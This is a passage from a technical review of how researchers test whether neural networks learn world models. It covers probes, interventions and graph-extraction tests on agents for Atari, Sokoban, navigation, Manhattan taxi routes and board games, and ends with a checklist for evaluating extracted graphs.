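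The ball's position is also visible in the frame, so these probes don't test whether the model remembers anything hidden. The part of IRIS that turns images into tokens already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly handles changes over time, which probes of single frames can miss.

In DIAMOND, the choice of probe and layer matters more. The linear probe did best at the network's narrow middle layer. At one later layer its R² was −0.27, while a nonlinear probe reached 0.91. Linear probes tracked the ball better in Pong, with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

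For the interventions, Zhang moved IRIS's vectors along the probes' directions. The further a vector was moved, the more the predicted tokens changed, with a correlation of at least 0.96. The largest move changed the predictions about 16 times as much along the paddle's direction as along the ball's. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. But moving a vector further in almost any direction will tend to change the predictions more, and Zhang doesn't report results for random directions. Zhang also measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended position.

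Zhang also examined IRIS's 40 attention heads, which determine how much the transformer draws on each earlier token. The four most selective heads focused on different parts of the image. In a separate test, Zhang replaced the image's 16 tokens one at a time. Replacing the token that covered the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. The test shows which parts of the image the predictions depend on, but not how the network represents a transition. Zhang notes that both games are two-dimensional and that pushing a vector along a single direction is a coarse test.

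### Perfect probes and wrong transitions

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* examines a world model's representation and its transitions separately. Let r(s) be the latent vector for state s, f the environment's true transition function, and f̂ the one the model has learned. The paper calls the model faithful if different states always have different vectors and

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

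for every state s and action a. On the ring, predicting a clockwise move from the vector for place 1 should give the vector for place 2.

The paper's measure of this is latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model starts from a vector z and receives a recorded sequence of H actions, but no further observations. Its predicted vector ẑ is then compared with the vector it forms when it does see those observations:

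LRC(H) = 1 − (sum of ‖z_H − ẑ_H‖²) / (sum of ‖z_H − average z_H‖²)

The sums run over all test episodes. An LRC of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the model does no better than predicting the average vector.

A model can have a high LRC without being faithful. For example, a network on the ring might record only whether its place number is odd or even. Every move switches between the two, so the network could predict its own vectors perfectly without being able to distinguish places 1, 3 and 5. The researchers therefore also used probes to check how much of the true state the vectors contain.

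The researchers tested three world models on simple control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and moving an arm to a target (Reacher). DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn from rewards. LeWM learns to predict its own latent vectors from recordings without rewards, and a separate planner chooses its actions. They trained versions on images and on the true physical state.

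DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their rollouts were poor. On CartPole, a version of TD-MPC2 given single images and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, compared with 878 for a version given the full physical state. The image-based version's LRC at 30 steps was only 5%, compared with 83% for the full-state version. The researchers suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for errors in the learned transitions. These networks could also contain information about the dynamics, as did the Q-values that Letcher and colleagues inverted.

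In CartPole, the image-based rollouts of all three models diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. Nonlinear probes still read positions well, with errors mostly 0–7% of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels. For velocities, the range was 3–22%, and models trained on images did much worse than those trained on physical states.

A single image doesn't show how fast something is moving, so states that differ only in velocity are aliased. When TD-MPC2 and LeWM received only one image at a time, their velocity errors rose to about 130% of the control's error. Adding the true velocities to TD-MPC2's usual three images raised its LRC at ten steps from 30% to 81%.

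But velocity explains only part of the problem. The researchers also passed the physical state through a reversible function that scrambled its coordinates without losing information. LeWM solved CartPole with one layer of scrambling but failed with two. Accurate short rollouts don't guarantee success either. With one image and the true velocities, LeWM had an LRC of 94% at 30 steps, but swinging the pole up takes longer than that, and its reward was only 195, compared with 757 when it received the physical state.

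To show directly what probes can miss, the researchers replaced the learned model with CartPole's real simulator, added noise to its transitions, and had a planner use it to choose actions. The vector was the true state, so a probe could read it with an R² of 1 at every noise level, but the LRC and the reward both fell as the noise grew. When the researchers scrambled the coordinates reversibly, a linear probe did poorly even without noise, while a nonlinear probe's R² stayed at 1.

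The probe can score perfectly even when the transition function is wrong, because it reads one vector at a time and never runs that function. On the ring, a network could have a separate vector for each place, so the probe would identify every node correctly. The same network could still predict that a clockwise move from place 3 leads to place 2, which would put a wrong edge in the graph.

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found a similar gap between probe scores and performance in trained models. In PushT, where an agent must push a T-shaped block into position, linear probes could read the state from four models almost equally well (R² of 0.89 or 0.90), but the models' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

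The CartPole experiments are counterexamples, not proof that all latent world models have inaccurate transitions. All three environments are deterministic and continuous, and the researchers leave open how the results extend to discrete environments like the ring.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In continuous space, a researcher can also try to decode a whole map at once. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate simulated houses without vision. The agents received their position and heading relative to the start, and the goal's coordinates, but no information about walls, so the same reading could come from very different rooms.

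The agents reached 95% of their goals in unfamiliar houses. Agents without memory almost never did, and performance improved with memory length up to about 1,000 past steps. The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory identified with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy.

The researchers then trained a second network to use an agent's final memory to map the free space within 2.5 metres of its path. The overlap between the predicted and true maps, divided by the total area they covered, averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory of the same path. Some of the map probably came from regularities in how houses are built, because when an agent had followed one wall, the network often drew a parallel wall to complete a corridor.

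In another experiment, a new agent began the same journey with the first agent's final memory. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. Not all of this gain came from the memory, since the new agent had its own training. With a trained agent's memory, it scored 13 points higher than with a blank memory or an untrained agent's. The transferred memory was equally useful for the return journey. The memory therefore contained usable information about the layout, but the first agent may not have used that information in the same way.

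The researchers were less able to recover an agent's past positions on detours that had looped back, which suggests that the agent had forgotten those detours. They found no convincing evidence of decodable maps in agents with depth cameras, and suspect that vision let those agents solve the task more simply.

Turning such a map into a graph would require drawing edges between neighbouring patches of free space. Those edges would come from an assumption about geometry, not from the network's predictions. The agents also never had to work out which of several similar-looking places they were in, because they always received their coordinates.

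### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Later studies of recurrent agents have looked for plans, which reveal more about transitions than a map of free space does. Most of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The agent sees the whole board, so there is no aliasing. Its network, DRC, has a separate vector for every square and updates these vectors several times before each move. No part of the network is trained as a world model.

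Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than controls that read the board itself. Their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, so the network was improving its plan while it waited.

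The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
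| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size sometimes worked, which shows why interventions need controls too.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a DRC network on harder levels. They used a more precise intervention, which raises a probe's score to a chosen value only if it is lower:

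h′ = h + (w/‖w‖²) × max(0, α − w · h)

For predictions with several classes, they also set the scores of the other classes to zero. The table compares how well each probe predicted the agent's future with how often changing its output changed the agent's action as intended:

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Effect in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
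| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, an intervention counts as a success if any of the alternative directions or choices works. The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but changing its output rarely had the intended effect.

The 7.1% for the agent's direction is far below the success rates of over 90% that Bush and colleagues found, but the interventions differed. Bush and colleagues repeatedly changed several squares in specially designed levels where both routes led to a solution. The 2024 study changed only the current square, so the vectors for other squares still held the old plan.

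In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read much of the plan without probes. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of these, a high number means that a box or the agent will leave the square in a particular direction, or in one of several. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

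Changing the agent-movement channels directly had the intended effect 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the earlier probe. The researchers explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't cause the agent's actions.

The weights that connect these channels come closer to a transition model. They form small grids, called kernels, each of which applies at every square. If a box's planned route moves right, one kernel extends it to the next square on the right. Another extends the route backwards from a target. Walls produce negative numbers that stop a route from passing through them, and the negative numbers can spread back along a route until the network abandons it. Multiplying the kernels' weights by 1.4 allowed an agent trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 level. Four other separately trained networks also had these kernels.

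Each kernel in effect contains one rule for many edges, such as that pushing right moves a box one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned transition model, but the rule covers a box's movement between squares, not transitions between whole game states. An open board of 64 squares with four boxes and one agent has about 38 million possible arrangements, and the analysis does not identify a separate node for each.

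The task also suited this kind of reading. DRC has a vector for every square, so the researchers knew where on the board each number belonged. An ordinary latent vector on the ring has no such layout, and a researcher can't tell from the colour which place to look for.

### Testing for hidden places on the ring

A probe of an agent trained on aliased observations needs a test that the current observation can't help it pass. Suppose a recurrent network predicts colours on the ring, and a researcher has recorded the network's vectors and the agent's true places during long random walks. The researcher keeps only moments when the agent sees red and has already seen green, so that its history is enough to determine its place. The probe then has to choose between places 1, 3 and 5. If it had to choose among all six places, it could get half of the answers right from the colour alone.

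Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/3, but a network that remembers only the last move and the previous colour could reach 2/3. Over a long random walk, one third of the red observations come immediately after green, which identifies the place, and the rest leave two possible places.

To test for longer memory, the researcher can also hold the recent history fixed, using the earlier example of an agent that shuttles between places 1 and 2 or between places 3 and 4. If one walk ends at place 1 and another at place 3 after ten such moves, the probe can tell them apart only if the vector contains older information. Its accuracy should be well above 1/2, and higher than with an untrained network or shuffled labels.

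The next step is to swap vectors between places. In a recurrent network, swapping whole vectors would prove very little, because an agent at place 1 that received a full vector from place 3 would simply repeat the predictions from the other walk. A more useful test replaces only the part that the probe reads:

h′ = h + Q(h_donor − h)

Here h_donor is a vector recorded at another red place, and Q keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the probe's directions. Ehrlich and colleagues similarly replaced only the part of a vector that held one belief. If the network uses this part to keep track of its place, the predictions for an agent at place 1 should change as follows:

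| Change to the vector | Colour after one clockwise move | Colour after one anticlockwise move | Colour after three clockwise moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blue | Green | Blue |
| Probe's part from place 3 | Blue | Blue | Green |
| Probe's part from place 5 | Green | Blue | Blue |
| Probe's part from another visit to place 1 | Blue | Green | Blue |
| Random part of the same size from place 3 | Blue | Green | Blue |

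After the swap from place 3, the current colour is still red and the prediction for one clockwise move is still blue. The anticlockwise prediction is the first to change. The prediction after three clockwise moves is a stricter check of whether the swap moved the network to place 3. If that prediction stayed blue, the three predictions would match none of the red places, and the swap would have changed one output without moving the network to place 3.

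If the probe is accurate but the swap has no effect, the network may ignore that part of the vector, or it may also store the place elsewhere. The researcher can swap larger parts of the vector, using random parts of the same size as controls. A transformer can also attend to vectors from earlier steps that still contain the old place.

Some agents choose actions without predicting colours. If such an agent takes the shortest route to green, it moves anticlockwise from place 1 and clockwise from place 5. When the agent is at place 1, replacing the part of its latent vector that the probe reads with the same part from place 5 should therefore reverse its move.

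For an agent that does make predictions, the researcher can also check the edges. The network simulates one move, using its own predicted colour if it needs an observation, and a probe trained on all six places classifies the resulting vector. A clockwise move from place 1 should produce a vector that the probe classifies as place 2. Twelve such checks cover the whole ring, but they can only find edges between places the researcher has already labelled.

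## Testing an extracted graph

Suppose somebody claims to have extracted the six-place ring from the agent that always moves clockwise. Their graph has six nodes, twelve correct edges and the action "clockwise" on every node. It matches the ring and predicts everything the agent does. But they could have drawn it from a plan of the ring without ever looking at the network. Judging the claim requires three separate questions:

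| Question | Test | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does the graph match the environment? | Compare its nodes and edges with the true ones, or follow its routes in the environment | It predicts the next observation perfectly but merges two places |
| Does it predict the agent's behaviour? | Give the agent and the graph the same new histories and compare the results | The new histories resemble the old ones, so a memorised routine would also pass |
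| Does it match what the network computes? | Move the network's vector from one node to another and check its later predictions | A probe can read the node from the vector, but the network makes no use of it |

If an agent has learned the wrong layout of its environment, a graph that correctly describes its network should contain the same errors.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north" or "southwest", but not the intersections along the way, so the transformer has to infer its location from the turns. They built three sets of routes, using shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks.

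Two tests are based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, and both define a state as the current intersection and the destination. The compression test takes two routes of equal length that reach the same state. It samples 30 continuations from the network after one route and checks whether the network also accepts them after the other. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 0.01. The pair fails if the network rejects any of the 30.

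The distinction test compares routes to two different states, using continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the correct route only. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts after only one route that are also legal on the street map after only that route.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
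|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| None (untrained network) | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% figures for legal turns are rounded. The random-walk network scores 100% on compression when continuations are limited to a single turn, but 50% on the full test. The one-turn score adds little to the first column, because two routes to the same intersection have the same legal next turns.

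Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each network's routes. They kept the intersections in their true positions and added real streets wherever a route was legal. At an illegal turn, their program added the false street that made the largest number of later turns legal. The random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map built from correct routes corrupted at the same error rate was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's mistakes.

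Detours also made the networks less reliable. When the researchers replaced 10% of the chosen turns with random legal ones, the network trained on shortest paths completed 8% of its routes legally, down from 99% without detours. The random-walk network was unaffected at that rate. With 75% of turns replaced, it completed 74% of routes, or 51% if the replacement was always the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

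A network trained on synthetic games of the board game Othello passed these tests, scoring 98% on compression and at least 99% on both parts of distinction. A network trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and had a distinction recall of 27%. With 10% random detours, the synthetic-game network completed 97% of its games legally, compared with 5% for the championship-game network. The two networks had looked similar in earlier tests, which checked legal next moves and used probes.

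### What a network learns next

These tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead examined how networks generalise to new tasks. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict the moves of an agent on a line of five positions. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned each network on a few labelled sequences, and checked how it labelled other sequences. They repeated this with many sets of labels.

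If the network groups sequences by position, those that end at the same position should get the same label, and those that end at different positions should often get different ones. In this table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than an uninformative model:

| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
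| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training clearly helped the LSTM on the line, but on Othello the trained transformer did no better on either measure than an untrained one given the same labels. The networks tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, which is like merging places 2 and 4 on the ring. When a network was fine-tuned to output the board, even the boards it got wrong often had the same legal moves as the true board.

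In another experiment, a transformer predicted planetary orbits with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

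A poor score shows that a network doesn't generalise according to the world model the researchers chose, but the network might have learned a different one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer with a long context predicts orbits by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier points, as Kepler did, while one with a short context computes forces from the most recent positions. The long-context transformer could fail a test for Newton's laws and still have a consistent way of predicting orbits.

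### Are the tests too strict?

A pair fails the compression test if the network rejects even one of 30 continuations. If each continuation independently had a 98% chance of being treated alike after both routes, the network would still fail about 45% of pairs (1 − 0.98³⁰). The score also depends on the probability threshold. If a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other, the pair fails, though the predictions hardly differ.

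When Vafa and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1, the random-walk network's compression score fell to 16%. When they lowered it to 0.0001, the score rose to 79%, with distinction precision of 100% and distinction recall of 97%. At 0.000001, compression reached 99%, but distinction recall fell to 11%. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent at every threshold, which seems harsh given the results at 0.0001.

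Some of the original failures also came from short training. Teoh and colleagues trained on the random walks for six epochs instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Their ordinary transformer, which had the 65% compression score mentioned earlier, completed 85% of routes with random detours. NextLat completed 95%, and the errors in its reconstructed map were few and mostly local. But a network trained with a different method completed 87% despite a compression score of only 32%, so compression is an unreliable guide to how well a network handles detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from predicting several tokens at once, whereas Teoh and colleagues found no gain.

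Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) give the most detailed reply in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found a largely accurate street map inside the original random-walk network. In layer 18, they averaged the vectors for each intersection and used the nearest average to identify the network's current location. This was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected from the compression test, including the 94 that failed it, both routes gave the correct shared intersection.

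The researchers trace the failures to the continuation. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions of its latent vector. On long and unusual routes, the signal for the correct intersection weakens, and a wrong one can take over. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the two routes, compression fell from 98% to 17%, although the starting intersection remained readable. When they strengthened the correct location signal after every move, compression rose from 52% to 69% and success on detours from 63% to 72%.

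The network therefore contains much more of the street map than its reconstructed routes suggest, but it still can't use that map reliably. Vafa and colleagues defined a recovered world model by the sequences a network accepts, and this network still fails by that definition. Although the true street map describes much of what the network represents fairly well, it predicts the network's behaviour on long routes poorly. Some errors remain after the signal is strengthened, which suggests that losing track of the location is only part of the problem.

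Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the threshold is ad hoc and point out that no method can guarantee learning the exact set of legal sequences from examples alone. The most we can ask for is soundness, meaning that the network never makes an illegal move. To test this, they built an opponent for chess-playing transformers that always chooses the legal move that maximizes the probability the network gives to any single illegal reply.

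None of their 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests, but the opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39% of games that began with moves from the training data and 86% of those that began with 60 random moves. So a test without a threshold can be even harder to pass. An opponent that chose the moves to which the network gave the lowest probability, as in the taxi detours, did no better than one that chose at random.

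### Comparing the measures on the ring

The measures used in earlier experiments can give very different results for the same graph. This table shows their results for two faulty graphs of the ring. One merges places 2 and 4, which leaves five nodes, and the other splits place 3 into two equivalent copies, which makes seven.

| Measure | Places 2 and 4 merged | Place 3 split |
|---|---|---|
| Next colour correct | 100% | 100% |
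| Colour after two moves correct | 92% | 100% |
| Node purity | 83% | 100% |
| Edge recall | 67% | 100% |
| Edge precision | 67% | 100% |
| Graph edit distance | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Plans that reach the goal | 53% | 100% |

The calculations assume that the agent spends equal time in each place, chooses its moves at random, and knows which node it is at. For the two colour measures, the merged node causes errors only when the agent makes two moves in the same direction from it. That happens in one sixth of all two-move predictions. Guessing gets half of those right, so the accuracy is 11/12, or 92%.

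For purity, we match the merged node to place 2. The match is wrong whenever the agent is at place 4, which is one sixth of the time. If we count actions separately, the graph and the ring each have twelve edges. Eight of the graph's edges are correct under this match, so precision and recall are both 67%. But if we let the merged node stand for either place, every edge in the graph corresponds to a real one and no real edge is missing, so both scores rise to 100%. An edge score therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they matched the nodes.

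The edit distance keeps one edge for each ordered pair of nodes, as in Dedieu and colleagues' graphs. Unlike purity and the edge scores, it penalises the harmless copy of place 3. Removing that copy takes five changes, so the distance is 5/(18 + 23), or 0.12.

For each of the 30 trips between two different places, we look up a shortest route on the graph and follow it without replanning. If two routes or actions look equally good, we choose between them at random. On average, only 16 of the 30 trips end at the right place when we use the merged graph. For example, a trip from place 2 to place 4 fails because both places are the same node in that graph, so the planner returns an empty route.

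Plan success is usually the most informative of these measures for navigation, as it was in the 15 by 20 rooms. However, it depends on the choice of trips, and an agent that replans after every move may succeed despite errors in the graph. It also doesn't measure whether the network itself uses the graph.

### Moving the network between nodes

A graph matches what the network computes only if each node behaves as a single state, so we check this first. We take two histories assigned to the same node, give the network the same further actions after each, and compare its predictions. The ring's merged node fails this check if the predictions for places 2 and 4 differ.

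If the nodes pass, the next step is to move the network from one to another. Let c_i be the average of the vectors assigned to node i. To move from node i to node j, we replace the current vector h with

h′ = h + (c_j − c_i)

This keeps whatever distinguishes the current history from others at node i. If the graph is right, those differences shouldn't affect the predictions. We then run the network from h′ without new observations and compare its predicted colours with those along the graph's path from node j.

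The test has to cover many pairs of nodes and continue for several moves. The ring has 30 ordered pairs of places and 64 sequences of six actions, so a complete test takes 1,920 runs. Only predictions that should change after the edit are worth counting. For instance, places 1 and 3 give the same colour at four of the six steps of a clockwise lap, so an edit between them that had no effect would still match the graph at two thirds of the steps. The earlier controls for interventions, such as random changes of the same size, apply here too.

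Beckmann and colleagues ran shorter versions of this test on the taxi network. In one, they chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves, then shifted the vector from the first to the second. The network chose the correct move for the second intersection in 93% of 200 cases, versus 0% without the edit and 8% with random intersections.

To test the streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move, and looked at which intersection's signal grew most. That intersection was the correct neighbour for 77% of streets, and for 93% the correct neighbour was among the top five of 4,516 candidates. This is good evidence that the network represents many of the map's edges. But each test checks only one move after the edit, so the results don't show that the network would keep following the map from its new location.

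In a transformer, the earlier vectors also cause difficulty because they still contain the old location. On routes of about 30 moves, removing location information from the earlier vectors reduced the researchers' accuracy in identifying the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. A longer test would probably require editing several of these vectors or repeating the edit after each move.

An accurate probe can't replace this test. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the chessboard from their networks. When an opponent trying to mislead the probe provoked a network into an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board the probe read, so the network had apparently not used that board to choose its move. But they probed only the last layer. The taxi network's location was easiest to change in layer 11 of 48, so the chess networks might have a usable board in an earlier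 layer.

### Controls

A graph should be tested on histories that weren't used to build it, including some that are longer or take unusual routes. In the taxi network's routes between randomly chosen places, only 5.4% of situations were at least 60 moves into a route and at least 20 moves from the destination, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution, so a test on ordinary routes would have missed most of the failures.

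Blocking an edge helps separate what the planner can do from what the agent can do. In the earlier example of a wall between places 6 and 1, the planner finds a detour once we delete two edges. We can then let the agent walk into the wall and check whether its later predictions or actions account for it. If they don't, the extracted graph is still useful for planning, but the agent can't update its own knowledge in the same way.

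We can repeat the extraction on one network to see how much the graph depends on randomness in the extraction method, and extract graphs from networks trained with different random seeds to see how much it depends on the particular network. In both cases, we should merge equivalent nodes and ignore node names before comparing graphs. But agreement doesn't prove that a graph is correct, since all the networks could fail to distinguish the same two places.

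As with probes, researchers should also run the whole procedure on an untrained network. If the edges come from recorded moves, those moves already contain information about the environment, and a clustering program may recover some of it from random vectors. Beckmann and colleagues predicted the latitude of intersections from an untrained network's vectors with an R² of 0.53, compared with 0.99 for the trained one.

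### A short checklist

- Does the claim concern the environment, the agent's behaviour or the network's computation, and does the test address the same thing?
- Did the nodes and edges come from the network, from recorded moves, or from labels supplied by the researchers?
- Do histories assigned to the same node still give the same predictions several moves later?
- How did the researchers match nodes to places, and would their score reveal both merged and duplicated places?
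- Do routes planned on the graph work in the environment, including after someone blocks an edge?
- After an edit moves the network to another node, do all its later predictions follow the graph?
- Do the results hold for unfamiliar histories, other random seeds and other thresholds?
- How good a graph does the same method produce from an untrained network?
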